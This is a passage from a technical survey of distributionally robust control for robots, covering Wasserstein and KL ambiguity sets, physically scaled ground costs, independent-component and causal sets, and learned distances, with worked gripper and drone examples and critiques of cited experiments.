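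The real transition distribution is unknown during training, so the method uses the variance of next states sampled from several simulators, multiplied by a weight. As and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, a large enough weight makes this product an upper bound on the required penalty with high probability. One assumption is that the real transition distribution lies within a fixed KL divergence of the simulators' average. The Wasserstein guarantee therefore depends on a KL condition, which fails if the real robot can reach a next state that no simulator allows.

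Ordinary domain randomization can fail to keep a robot within a safety limit even when the simulators closely match reality. In an example from As and colleagues, every simulator makes the same small error. Suppose one command leads to a costly state with a probability of 55% in simulation but 60% in reality, and a second command does so with a probability of 50% in simulation but 55% in reality. If the limit is 55% and the first command earns more reward, training chooses it and the real robot exceeds the limit. Adding more simulators with the same error wouldn't help.

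Training on a wider range of simulators may not help either. In a simulated racing task, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the safety limit. The test simulator included tyre forces and motor dynamics that the training simulators lacked.

#### The tests on real robots

As and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled racing car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. The Go1's safety cost was the number of time steps at which any joint was close to its limit.

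On both robots, policies trained with the variance penalty met the safety budget, while those trained with ordinary domain randomization met it in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. The penalty also improved the car's driving because it produced slower policies, which overshot the target less often. On the Go1, policies from both methods followed commands about equally well. Policies from a competing robust method completed only 12% of their Go1 trials without falling, though they were trained in a single simulator without domain randomization.

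For the car, As and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of reducing the safety budget during training. Even a budget of zero didn't make the real car safe, because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met it. This is evidence for a penalty that varies with the situation, although the simpler approach might have worked with a better training algorithm.

The hardware results don't verify the theorem's assumptions, and they depend on the penalty weight. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large weight on the real robot, then reducing it until the measured safety cost is close to the budget. A large enough initial weight can make the first trial safe without any real data, but an engineer has to judge how large it must be from knowledge of the simulator. The later, less cautious policies also depend on measurements from the real robot.

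## Building physical knowledge into the distance

For an environment with several parameters, the default ground cost is Euclidean distance. If the parameters are a position in metres, a slope in radians and a payload in kilograms, this distance adds the squares of quantities with different units. Recording the payload in grams would make every difference in payload count a thousand times as much, which would change the ambiguity set although nothing physical has changed. The set also includes distributions with physically impossible environments. For example, a 1-Wasserstein radius of 0.01 allows the friction coefficient to fall from 0.6 to −0.4 in 1% of environments.

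Engineers can correct these faults by building what they know about the robot and its surroundings into the distance. This often lowers the bound, but the certificate then depends on that knowledge being right.

### Choosing and scaling the parameters

For a robot with a camera, the first step is again to describe the environment by physical quantities instead of pixels. If a short list of quantities is adequate, the engineer then has to decide how much a change in each one adds to the distance. If no short list is adequate, the engineer may have to learn a distance from data.

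Suppose a gripper has two fingers that each squeeze a box with a force of 24.5 N. It can hold about $5\mu$ kg, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. Losing 0.1 in friction therefore uses up as much grip as adding 0.5 kg, and a ground cost that prices the two changes equally is

$$d=\frac{|\mu-\mu'|}{0.1}+\frac{|m-m'|}{0.5\ \text{kg}} .$$

A 1-Wasserstein radius of 1 then allows an average change of 0.1 in friction, 0.5 kg in mass, or a combination such as 0.05 in friction and 0.25 kg in mass.

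The table shows how the scaling affects the certificate when every nominal box weighs 2 kg and friction is uniform between 0.5 and 0.7, so that the gripper never drops a box. It gives the worst-case drop rate in the smallest ball that contains each of two mild shifts, neither of which actually causes any drops.

| Mass change priced like 0.1 in friction | Ball covers boxes 0.1 kg heavier | Ball covers friction 0.02 lower |
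|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg (adding the raw numbers) | 62% | 17% |
| 0.5 kg | 17% | 17% |
| 5 kg | 17% | 100% |

The adversary causes failure through whichever change, in mass or friction, requires less distance. If the distance uses the raw numbers, a ball that allows 0.1 kg of extra mass also allows friction to fall by 0.1, which does five times as much harm. If the distance weights friction very heavily, a ball that includes a small loss of friction must also allow an extra 1 kg on average, which is enough to make every run fail.

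The best scaling depends on the failure. A heavy payload may tip a mobile robot over even when friction hardly matters, so a scaling that suits the gripper could be a poor one for tipping. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) describes earlier work that also scales distance by harm, using a Mahalanobis distance, which is Euclidean distance after rotating and stretching the axes. Shifts count as larger in directions that have a larger effect on the expected loss.

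Aolaritei and colleagues note that raising the ground cost while keeping the radius fixed shrinks the set of distributions. An engineer who assigns a higher ground cost to harmful changes therefore has to check that the radius is still large enough to cover the real shift.

### Ruling out impossible values

The simplest way to exclude negative friction is to allow only distributions over feasible values, which is equivalent to treating every other value as infinitely far away. Physical limits might include the end stops of a joint, the top speed of a motor or the heaviest box a warehouse accepts.

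Such limits can lower a failure bound to zero or leave it unchanged. Suppose friction never falls below 0.42 and a scale rejects boxes above 2.05 kg. The gripper can hold 2.1 kg at the lowest friction, so the worst-case drop rate is zero at any radius. If the scale accepts boxes up to 2.2 kg, the adversary can combine low friction with a box too heavy for the gripper to hold. With the balanced weighting of friction and mass and the same radius as before, the bound is then 17%, the same as without the limits.

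Limits on the errors matter more when the loss can grow without bound. In a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$, the adversary can move a share $\rho/M$ of runs by a distance $M$. If the loss is the squared tracking error, this adds roughly $\rho M$ to the average loss, so the worst case is infinite unless something limits $M$. The engineer can restrict the errors to a bounded region or use a 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on the squared length of each move.

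Aolaritei and colleagues also extend their rule for propagating a set through a linear system to restricted sets. An engineer can therefore restrict the disturbances once, and the propagated set will contain only states that feasible disturbances can produce.

### Separate radii for independent sources

Friction and payload often have unrelated causes, so a single radius that the adversary can spend entirely on one of them may be too generous. Chaouach and colleagues give each independent component its own radius. Let $P_k$ be the nominal distribution of component $k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ its radius. Their product set contains the distributions

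$$Q_1\otimes\dots\otimes Q_n\quad\text{with}\quad W_p(Q_k,P_k)\le\varepsilon_k\ \text{ for every }k .$$

Each component can shift within its own ball, but the components stay independent. The resulting set of joint distributions isn't convex, because mixing two of them usually makes the components dependent. This nonconvexity makes many worst-case problems hard to solve.

Chaouach and colleagues therefore define a larger, convex set, which they call a multi-transport hyperrectangle. It contains every distribution that a single transport plan $\gamma$ can reach from $P=P_1\otimes\dots\otimes P_n$ while keeping the average movement of each component within its own limit:

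$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[d_k(E_k,E_k')^p\big]\le\varepsilon_k^p\quad\text{for every }k .$$

Its dual is like the ordinary Wasserstein dual, but with a separate price $t_k$ for each component:

$$\inf_{t_1,\dots,t_n\ge0}\Big\{\sum_k t_k\varepsilon_k^p+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_y\Big(c(y)-\sum_k t_k\,d_k(x_k,y_k)^p\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The two sets can give very different bounds. Suppose a gripper drops a box only if the box is both slippery and heavy, and each condition occurs independently in 10% of nominal runs. The nominal drop rate is then 1%. If each condition can become up to 5 percentage points more common, the worst case in the product set is 15% of 15%, or 2.3%. In the multi-transport set it is 11%, because the adversary can make heavy boxes slippery and slippery boxes heavy, so that every change causes a drop.

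#### Why fewer samples are enough

A Wasserstein ball around a sample must be large enough to allow for gaps between the sampled points, and with many parameters these gaps shrink slowly as samples are added. Covering six parameters with ten values of each takes a million points. If the parameters form two independent groups of three, a thousand samples can cover each group just as finely. Pairing every recorded value of one group with every recorded value of the other then gives a million combinations.

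With the 1-Wasserstein distance, halving the guaranteed sampling error takes about 64 times as many samples when the six parameters are treated together, but eight times as many when they are treated as two groups. In general, the rate at which the guaranteed error shrinks depends on the size of the largest group rather than the total number of parameters. The guarantee also has a constant that grows with the number of groups, so the structured set may not be smaller when data are scarce.

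The confidence levels multiply, so if the ball for each of two components contains its true distribution with 95% confidence, the structured set contains the true joint distribution with about 90% confidence.

#### A drone station and a power supply

Chaouach and colleagues tested the multi-transport set on choosing a site for a drone charging station in a region 5 units wide. They had 50 samples of the positions of two independent drones and repeated the simulation 30 times. With the multi-transport set, 60% of the chosen sites were within 0.3 units of the best one, compared with 13% with an ordinary Wasserstein ball.

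Most of this improvement probably came from recombining the samples. The cost applied only when both drones were in the charging area, which happened 1% of the time, so fifty joint samples have a 61% chance of containing no such case. But each drone was in the area 10% of the time, so pairing the two drones' positions across samples almost always produces cases where both are there.

Recombination requires much more computation as the number of components grows. With twenty samples of each component, two components give 400 combinations and ten give about ten trillion. In *Tractable Reformulations of DRO Problems over Structured Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2025) reduce the number by clustering nearby combinations. To preserve the original guarantee, they enlarge each radius by the distance that clustering moved the corresponding component.

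The 2025 paper also turns the worst-case problem into finite optimization problems for several cases, including quadratic and piecewise linear costs, the probability of entering a region with flat sides, and constraints that must hold with a stated probability.

In a simulated power-supply problem, the ordinary ball needed a radius of 0.60 to satisfy the supply constraint in 90% of repeated samples. The smallest ball enclosing the structured set had a radius of 0.461. Clustering the 400 combinations into 72 increased that radius only to 0.464. The structured sets also led to smaller orders of extra power. However, the radii came from many simulated datasets with a known true distribution, which an engineer wouldn't have.

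Chaouach and colleagues leave model predictive control and groups of robots to future work. Their components can come from separate datasets of different sizes, so an engineer could measure friction with a test sled and take payloads from warehouse records without recording the two together.

#### Independent noise in linear control

Product sets are already used in linear quadratic control, which minimizes squared state errors and commands in a linear system. *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2023) uses a 2-Wasserstein set that keeps the initial state, the disturbances and the measurement errors independent. Requiring independence again makes the set non-convex.

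*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen et al., 2025) shows that if the nominal noise in a linear quadratic control problem is zero-mean Gaussian, the best controller is linear and the worst-case noise is also zero-mean Gaussian, but with a larger covariance. The result covers the 2-Wasserstein distance, KL divergence and several other measures, so for quadratic costs the choice between them affects how the covariance grows but not the form of the controller. The result doesn't extend to collision probabilities, which aren't quadratic.

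### Restricting the shape of the noise

An engineer may also know the general shape of a distribution and can then consider only symmetric, single-peaked or elliptical distributions, for example. An elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, has constant density on each of a family of nested ellipsoids.

Within one elliptical family, the mean and covariance determine the distribution. A 2-Wasserstein ball then reduces to a limit on these two quantities. For a single disturbance with nominal mean $\hat m$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the limit is

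$$(m-\hat m)^2+(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2\le\rho^2 .$$

With a radius of 1 cm, the mean can move by 1 cm or the standard deviation can rise from 5 cm to 6 cm, but not both.

Knowing the shape of the error distribution can greatly reduce the clearance a robot needs. Suppose its sideways error has zero mean and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the average of the worst 5% of errors must not reach a wall. The robot needs 21 cm of clearance if the errors are Gaussian, but 44 cm if they can have any distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

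Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, study density control, which steers the whole distribution of a robot's state towards a target instead of steering a single trajectory. They include such restrictions in their definition of the ambiguity set, but then assume nothing about the shape of the noise, so their obstacle constraints use the larger clearance. Their worst-case quadratic cost is the same with or without the restriction when the nominal distribution is elliptical.

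In simulation, the robust controller broke a position constraint less often than ordinary covariance steering, which controls the spread of the state under known noise. When the vehicle faced the widest Gaussian noise in the set, the robust controller broke the constraint in 0.1% of runs and the ordinary one in 5.5%. Under heavy-tailed noise, the rates were 0.3% and 3.5%.

They also simulated a quadrotor landing in turbulence. At a mean wind speed of 20 m/s, robust control reduced the horizontal spread of landing positions by factors of about five and seven in the two directions, although the quadrotor wandered more before landing. Even in the nominal wind of 1 m/s, the spread under robust control was about a third of the baseline's. Some of the advantage therefore came from a tighter controller, and an ordinary controller with a stricter landing target might also have beaten the baseline.

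The published constraints appear to contain an error. They multiply the radius by the square of the largest factor by which the closed loop stretches disturbances, but with the distance used in the paper, they should multiply it by the factor itself. If the loop shrinks disturbances to a tenth of their size, the resulting allowance is a tenth of what it should be. The simulations are still evidence that the controller works, but they don't support the certificate as written.

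### Taking the ground cost from the dynamics

The dynamics themselves can supply a ground cost. If disturbances $w$ over a run produce the final state $x=Dw$, one natural price for displacing the state by $y$ is the smallest total squared disturbance that could do it:

$$c(y)=\min_{Dw=y}\|w\|^2=y^\top(DD^\top)^{-1}y .$$

This formula requires that the disturbances can reach every final state. It gives the same cost as Aolaritei and colleagues' propagation rule when the original cost is squared Euclidean distance. If motor commands replace $w$, the formula measures control effort.

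For example, let a cart roll freely for one second while a disturbance changes its velocity every tenth of a second. Pushing the cart 10 cm off course takes the least effort if it also ends up moving 14 cm/s faster. Pushing it the same distance without changing its final velocity takes almost five times as much effort. Euclidean distance ranks the two the other way round because it also counts the change in velocity.

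A ground cost can also make a Wasserstein bound easier to carry through time. Suppose the position and velocity errors of a controlled robot follow

$$x_1'=0.9\,x_1+x_2,\qquad x_2'=0.9\,x_2 .$$

The loop is stable, but a single step can multiply the Euclidean distance between two states by 1.53. With a 1 cm shift in the position disturbance at each step, the earlier Lipschitz recursion gives a bound of about 93 m after 20 steps. If the ground cost weights velocity differences 20 times as heavily as position differences, every step multiplies the distance by at most 0.925, and the bound never exceeds 14 cm, compared with a true limit of 10 cm.

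This is a simple contraction metric, a distance in which the closed loop always brings two states closer together. Finding one can be difficult for a nonlinear robot, and the new weighting doesn't give a tight bound for every disturbance. In this metric, a 1 cm/s shift in the velocity disturbance is as large as a 20 cm shift in position, so the same method bounds the effect of the velocity shift only at about 2.7 m, compared with a true limit of 1 m.

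### Adversaries that cannot see ahead

An ordinary Wasserstein ball over whole disturbance sequences gives the adversary foresight, because the transport plan can change an early disturbance according to what happens later. Suppose a gust near the end of a run pushes a drone 1 m left or right with equal probability, the adversary can change each disturbance by at most 5 cm, and an early push grows tenfold by the end of the run.

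If the adversary knows the gust's direction in advance, it can nudge the drone the same way before the gust arrives, and every run ends 1.55 m off course. Without that knowledge, the nudge adds to the gust in only half the runs and partly cancels it in the rest. If the drone hits something when it is 1.2 m off course, the worst-case failure rate is 100% with advance knowledge and 50% without it.

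Causal transport removes the foresight by restricting the plan. For a nominal sequence $w_1,\dots,w_T$ and a shifted sequence $w_1',\dots,w_T'$, it requires

$$\gamma(w_t'\mid w_1,\dots,w_T)=\gamma(w_t'\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)\quad\text{at every step }t .$$

Causal transport lets each shifted disturbance depend on the nominal disturbances so far, but not on later ones. The robust Bellman equation has a similar restriction, since its adversary chooses the next-state distribution based on the current state and command. Causal transport can also limit the total shift over a run, instead of allowing the full radius again at every step.

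Requiring the controller to be causal doesn't stop the adversary from matching early disturbances to later ones. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Regret Optimal Control using the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) designs controllers that react only to past disturbances, but it places a single ordinary Wasserstein ball around the whole disturbance process, which still allows this matching.

#### Applying the restriction in both directions

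Bi-causal transport imposes the same rule on the reverse plan, from the shifted sequence to the nominal one. *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024) uses the resulting nested distance for decisions made in stages. It gives an example of two processes that are almost identical in Wasserstein distance but far apart in nested distance, because they reveal information at different times. *A dynamic programming principle for multiperiod control problems with bicausal constraints* (2024) studies control problems under this two-way restriction.

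The difference matters if a robot relies on early warnings. Suppose a 1 cm puff of wind always comes before a 1 m gust from the same side at the test site, and the drone has learned to lean into it. A new site has the same gusts but no puffs. The ordinary distance between the two sites is only 1 cm, and a one-way causal plan can achieve it by removing the puffs.

The nested distance is 1.01 m because the reverse plan would have to recreate each puff before knowing the direction of the gust, and would match the wrong gust half the time. A small ball in the nested distance excludes the loss of the warning, even though losing it could make the drone crash, so one-way causal transport is safer here.

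### Using a causal model

Time order is only one kind of causal knowledge. An engineer may also know that rain affects floor friction, or that battery voltage affects motor speed. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) compares ways to use such knowledge.

A causal graph specifies which variables can affect which others but not how strongly. A set based only on the graph can therefore include distributions in which a weak effect has become strong. For example, if a motor's speed barely changes with temperature, the set could include a distribution in which it depends heavily on temperature. Ehyaei and colleagues also keep fixed the structural equations, which describe how each variable depends on its causes, and let only the independent noise terms shift.

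A simulator could supply these equations for a robot, with friction and payload among the independent inputs. Ehyaei and colleagues report that, when the equations are known, the radius needed to contain the true distribution shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the total number of variables. They also give a convergence guarantee for equations estimated from data. Their method isn't specific to robots, and a simulator that omits an important effect would still produce the wrong set.

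#### Giving KL the same structure

KL doesn't depend on units, because converting kilograms to grams rescales both densities by the same factor. The nominal density sets the scale instead, and if it is zero for negative friction values, the set excludes every distribution that gives those values positive probability.

The density can express dependence between parameters too. Suppose a simulator draws friction and payload from Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 kg. If the two are independent, lowering the mean friction by 0.1 and raising the mean payload by 0.5 kg gives a divergence of 1 nat. If wet boxes are usually both slippery and heavy, so that friction and payload have a correlation of −0.8, the same shift gives a divergence of only 0.56 nats. Lowering both means by those amounts gives 5 nats, because slippery boxes are rarely light.

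For a causal model, the KL divergence splits into one term per variable:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_k\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(x_k\mid\text{causes of }x_k)\,\big\|\,P(x_k\mid\text{causes of }x_k)\big)\Big].$$

An engineer can limit each term separately and set the limit to zero for any relationship that shouldn't change. The earlier delivery robot example did this implicitly by keeping the failure rate on each type of floor fixed.

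Separate limits also help when the variables are independent. In the gripper example, raising the share of slippery boxes from 10% to 15% is a shift of 0.0122 nats, and so is the same increase for heavy boxes. If each variable has its own limit of that size, the worst drop rate is 2.3%, as in the product set. A single ball with the combined radius of 0.0245 nats allows a drop rate of 3.9%, because the adversary can make boxes that are both slippery and heavy more frequent without making either condition much more common overall.

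### When the structure is wrong

These restrictions can also remove the real shift from the set. Suppose rain makes boxes slippery and heavy, so the two conditions always occur together. Each still affects 10% of boxes, but the gripper now drops 10% of all boxes instead of 1%. The product set certifies a drop rate of at most 2.3%. Checking the two frequencies separately wouldn't reveal the problem, since neither has changed.

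If the test data already contain this correlation, the certificate can fail without any shift. The recombined samples pair dry boxes' friction with wet boxes' masses, so the drop rate at the centre of the set is 1%, although the recorded rate is 10%. An engineer who has joint samples should compare these two rates before assuming independence. This check isn't possible if friction and payload come from separate datasets.

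One remedy is to model rain as a common cause of changes in friction and payload. The two may be nearly independent among wet boxes and among dry ones, and the frequency of rain can have its own radius. Another remedy is to use an ordinary ball large enough to include distributions in which friction and payload are dependent. If changing either condition counts as a distance of 1, a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.18 contains the new distribution, but the bound rises to 19%.

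A wrong assumption about the shape of the error distribution can also go unnoticed. Suppose a gust at the corner of a building pushes a robot 44 cm towards a wall in 5% of runs, and the robot drifts about 2 cm away from the wall in the rest. Its errors have the same mean and standard deviation as the Gaussian errors in the earlier example. With the 21 cm clearance based on Gaussian errors, the robot would hit the wall in 5% of runs, compared with about 2% if the errors were Gaussian.

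Feasible limits need evidence as well. The gripper's zero drop rate depended on friction never falling below 0.42, and one oily box would break that limit. An engineer who is unsure of a limit can widen it, or allow a small share of environments to violate it and add that share to the failure bound.

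## Learning the distance from the task

The gripper's ground cost was easy to scale because a formula relates its grip to friction and mass. No such formula gives the effect of a thicker mug handle on a grasp, or of dusk on a camera-based driving policy. An engineer can instead learn a distance from the robot's results, so that two environments are far apart only if the robot performs differently in them.

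Taken to its extreme, this idea makes the certificate circular. Suppose the distance between two environments is the difference in the robot's cost, which is 0 for a success and 1 for a failure. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is then the difference between their failure rates. With a nominal failure rate of 4.4% and a radius of 0.05, the bound is 9.4%, but the engineer can justify that radius only by already knowing that the failure rate will rise by at most 5 percentage points. A useful learned distance must depend partly on the environments themselves, so that someone can measure the shift without first knowing its effect on the failure rate.

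### A latent space that predicts cost

Ren and Majumdar call their method DRAGEN, for distributionally robust policy learning via adversarial generation of environments. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each environment into a short list of numbers $z$ and a decoder rebuilds the environment from that list. The space of these lists is the latent space. A third network, $h$, predicts the current policy's cost from $z$. The three networks train together to minimize

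$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{reconstruction}}+\alpha_1\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}+\alpha_2\mathcal L_{\text{Lipschitz}}+\alpha_3\mathcal L_{\text{size}} .$$

The Lipschitz term keeps an upper bound on the predictor's Lipschitz constant near a chosen value, 0.04 in the experiments. Two environments whose predicted costs differ by 0.2 must then be at least 5 units apart. The size term keeps the latent coordinates small, because the networks could otherwise meet the Lipschitz limit by multiplying them all by the same large factor.

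The Lipschitz limit forces environments apart when their predicted costs differ, but it doesn't bring them together when those costs are equal. The decoder also needs some separation between environments to reproduce their differences, so a feature that doesn't affect the robot can still add to the distance.

The ambiguity set is a 1-Wasserstein ball around the encoded training environments, with Euclidean distance in the latent space as the ground cost. Each round of training has four steps:

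1. Run the current policy in every environment in the dataset and record the costs.
2. Retrain the encoder, decoder and cost predictor on these results.
3. Take some environments $z_0$, move each one by gradient ascent on $h(z)-\lambda\|z-z_0\|$, and decode the results into new, harder environments.
4. Add these to the dataset and retrain the policy.

The number $\lambda$ is the price per unit of distance from the Wasserstein dual.

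#### The pendulum and its ablations

In the first test, a camera sits on a pendulum and faces a backdrop. The policy has to swing the pendulum up and balance it using only the camera's images. For each of seven digits, Ren and Majumdar trained policies on 200 handwritten examples from the MNIST dataset and tested them on the more cursive digits in the USPS dataset. They also removed the Lipschitz and size terms, one at a time. The table gives normalized rewards for four of the digits; higher is better.

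| Training method | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 7 | Digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 0.608 | 0.787 | 0.841 | 0.793 |
| DRAGEN without the Lipschitz term | 0.519 | 0.771 | 0.782 | 0.654 |
| DRAGEN without the size term | 0.532 | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.735 |
| Perlin noise (smooth random texture) | 0.540 | 0.797 | 0.814 | 0.732 |
| No added images | 0.551 | 0.761 | 0.803 | 0.724 |

Removing either term lowered the reward on all seven digits. Without the Lipschitz term, the method did worse on digits 2, 7 and 9 than training with no added images, so an adversary that searches a badly shaped space can hurt performance. Perlin noise did slightly better than DRAGEN on digit 3, but with randomly coloured backdrops, DRAGEN scored 0.715 and Perlin noise 0.627.

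The size of the perturbations mattered as much as the shape of the space. On digit 6, the reward was 0.842 when each new image had to raise the predicted cost by 20% of the cost's observed range. The reward was 0.785 with a target of 5% and 0.514 with a target of 50%, which made the images too difficult to learn from.

Another version used a coloured ellipse as a landmark on the backdrop. At first the generated images varied in colour and in the landmark's size and position. After several rounds the colours stopped changing, probably because the policy no longer depended on them.

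#### Grasping real objects

In the grasping task, each environment is an object. Ren and Majumdar first used a cost of 0 or 1, but gradient ascent produced little useful variety in the shapes. They replaced it with a graded cost based on the lowest friction coefficient at which the policy could lift the object. They trained on 255 simulated objects and compared DRAGEN with domain randomization, which here makes new objects by joining simple shapes at random. The simulated results are for a friction coefficient of 0.5.

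| Training method | 205 unseen objects, 3DNet | 330 objects, ShapeNetCore | 40 real objects, three policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 93.9% | 69.5% | 95% to 97.5% |
| Domain randomization | 86.1% | 67.9% | 90% |
| No added objects | 81.3% | 68.8% | 82.5% to 85% |

On the real arm, the DRAGEN policies picked up 38 or 39 of the 40 objects, a small but consistent advantage over the policies trained with domain randomization, which picked up 36. On ShapeNetCore, the differences are much smaller than the variation between training runs.

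#### What the theorem covers

Let $\hat P$ be the distribution of the encoded training environments and $\bar\gamma$ the upper bound on the predictor's Lipschitz constant. Ren and Majumdar's theorem is the usual Lipschitz bound, applied to the predicted cost:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[h(z)]\le\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat P}[h(z)]+\bar\gamma\rho .$$

With $\bar\gamma=0.04$ and a radius of 5, the average predicted cost can rise by at most 0.2. For the true cost $C(z)$ of the decoded environment, the corresponding statement has an extra term:

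$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[h]+\bar\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q\big[|C-h|\big].$$

The last term is the average prediction error under the shifted distribution. Testing the predictor on familiar environments doesn't bound this error, and gradient ascent moves the environments away from the predictor's training examples. DRAGEN simulates the new environments in the next round and retrains the predictor on them, which corrects some errors but doesn't bound the rest. The guarantee also excludes any real object that the decoder can't reproduce.

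Sampling error is much easier to handle. After freezing the networks, an engineer could encode 1,000 fresh environments and average their predicted costs. With 95% confidence, this average is at most 0.039 below the true mean of the predicted costs, however many dimensions the latent space has. Prediction error is the main obstacle. An engineer could remove it by finding a Lipschitz constant for the true cost in the latent space, but contact between a gripper and an object may make that constant infinite. Later methods with stronger guarantees avoid this problem by starting from systems whose costs the engineer can calculate exactly.

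### Tuning the distance to a controller's performance

*Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (Wu, Ning and Shi, 2025) learns a distance for linear systems with known dynamics. The set of distributions is built around recorded disturbance sequences, and its ground cost is $\|\Lambda(w-w')\|$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ weights differences in some directions more heavily than others. Physical weights set by hand have the same form, but here an algorithm chooses $\Lambda$ by solving two nested optimization problems.

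In the inner problem, $\Lambda$ is fixed, and a model predictive controller minimizes the worst-case cost over the set, subject to a limit on constraint violations. The outer problem simulates many runs of this controller from random starting states and adjusts $\Lambda$ to lower their average cost. The algorithm may find only a local optimum.

#### Why the radius has to change

Without a correction, the algorithm could make the controller look safer just by scaling up $\Lambda$, which shrinks a ball of fixed radius. Wu and colleagues prevent this by setting the radius to

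$$\varepsilon(\Lambda)=\sigma_{\max}(\Lambda)\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a valid radius for the ordinary Euclidean distance and $\sigma_{\max}(\Lambda)$ is the most that $\Lambda$ can stretch any vector. No move becomes more expensive by more than this factor, so

$$W_\Lambda(Q,\hat P)\le\sigma_{\max}(\Lambda)\,W(Q,\hat P).$$

Every distribution in the ordinary ball is therefore also in the learned one. If the ordinary ball contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, the learned ball does too, even if the algorithm used the same data to choose $\Lambda$.

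With this correction, the learned set always contains the ordinary ball, so its bound for any given controller is at least as high. Suppose the ordinary radius is 1 cm, and $\Lambda$ gives a weight of 1 to sideways disturbances and 0.1 to forward ones. The corrected radius is still 1 cm, so the learned set allows average shifts of 1 cm sideways or 10 cm forward. Any improvement therefore has to come from choosing a different controller. The engineer can then certify that controller with the ordinary ball, which is equally valid and gives a bound that is at least as tight.

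The theorem covers sampling error, not a shift after deployment. If the deployment distribution may also lie up to $s$ away, in the ordinary distance, from the distribution the data were sampled from, the triangle inequality gives a valid radius of $\sigma_{\max}(\Lambda)(\varepsilon+s)$.

#### The experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-dimensional linear system and an inventory problem, with ten recorded sequences for each. One baseline used the ordinary Wasserstein distance, and the other learned $\Lambda$ from a single starting state.

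| Controller | Average cost, linear system | Constraint violations, linear system | Average cost, inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance | 862.8 | 8.0% | 808.5 |
| Distance learned from one starting state | 84.9 | 7.8% | 549.8 |
| Distance learned from many starting states | 46.2 | 7.8% | 397.9 |

On the linear system, the full method reduced the average cost by 94.6% compared with using the ordinary distance. The paper's text gives 90.2%, which is the reduction for the version with one starting state. All three controllers kept violations below the 10% limit.

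The linear system has an unusual cost, the absolute value of one weighted sum of all the states and commands in a run. Positive and negative values can cancel, so a low cost doesn't necessarily mean small errors. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the learned distance from that of tuning. The learned controllers used simulated runs that measured the final cost, and an ordinary controller with weights tuned on the same runs might also have improved.

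The experiments provide little evidence about the confidence level, because ten sequences are very few for estimating a ten-dimensional distribution (five steps of a two-dimensional disturbance).

### Limiting only the errors that raise the cost

A ball limits the difference between the estimated and true distributions in every direction, including differences that would lower the cost or leave it unchanged. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, replace the ball with a single limit on the average cost of a candidate solution. Their method applies to a finite list of outcomes whose costs are known for every possible decision:

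1. Use one part of the data to find a candidate decision, and list its cost $v_i$ for each outcome $i$.
2. Use the rest of the data to calculate a number $\alpha$ that exceeds the candidate's true average cost with the required confidence.
3. Let the ambiguity set contain every distribution $q$ with $\sum_i q_iv_i\le\alpha$.
4. Choose the decision with the lowest worst-case average cost over this set.

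If $\alpha$ is high enough, the set contains the true distribution, so the worst case over the set is a valid bound for every decision at once. The final decision can therefore differ from the candidate and keep the guarantee. Its bound never exceeds $\alpha$, because the candidate can still be chosen.

Suppose the engineer knows the failure rate of each of the delivery robot's controllers on each type of floor. The first controller is the candidate, and 1,000 fresh observations give the share of each floor type.

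| Floor | Observed share | First controller fails | Second controller fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Wet | 9% | 10% | 30% |
| Oily | 1% | 60% | 10% |
| All floors | 100% | 2.4% | 3.7% |

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives $\alpha=4.7\%$ with 95% confidence. With this $\alpha$, oily floors can make up at most 6.2% of the total, but wet floors can make up 41% if none are oily, because the set is tight only where the first controller is vulnerable.

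This approach needs less data because it estimates one average instead of a whole distribution. With 50 outcomes, 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, a standard total variation set needs a radius of about 0.14, which can add 14% of the cost range to the bound. Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9%, however many outcomes there are. Schuurmans and Patrinos use a sharper bound that depends on the sorted costs in the sample.

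They tested the method on placing three bicycle stations among 50 points of interest, with 100 simulated datasets of each size. It gave lower cost bounds than total variation, KL and Wasserstein sets with the same 99% confidence, and the station locations it chose also had lower true costs. However, they set the Wasserstein radius to the total variation radius multiplied by the greatest distance between two points. The resulting Wasserstein set contains the total variation set, so its cost bound could never have been lower than total variation's. The result is good evidence for the cost-aware set with small samples, but it doesn't show that this set is better than a Wasserstein set with a well-chosen radius.

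As with the learned matrix, the guarantee assumes that the distribution doesn't change after calibration. To allow for a shift of 0.0819 nats in the floor types, the engineer could raise $\alpha$ from 4.7% to 15.4%, using the same binary KL calculation as for the cylinders.

#### Choosing the set from the same data

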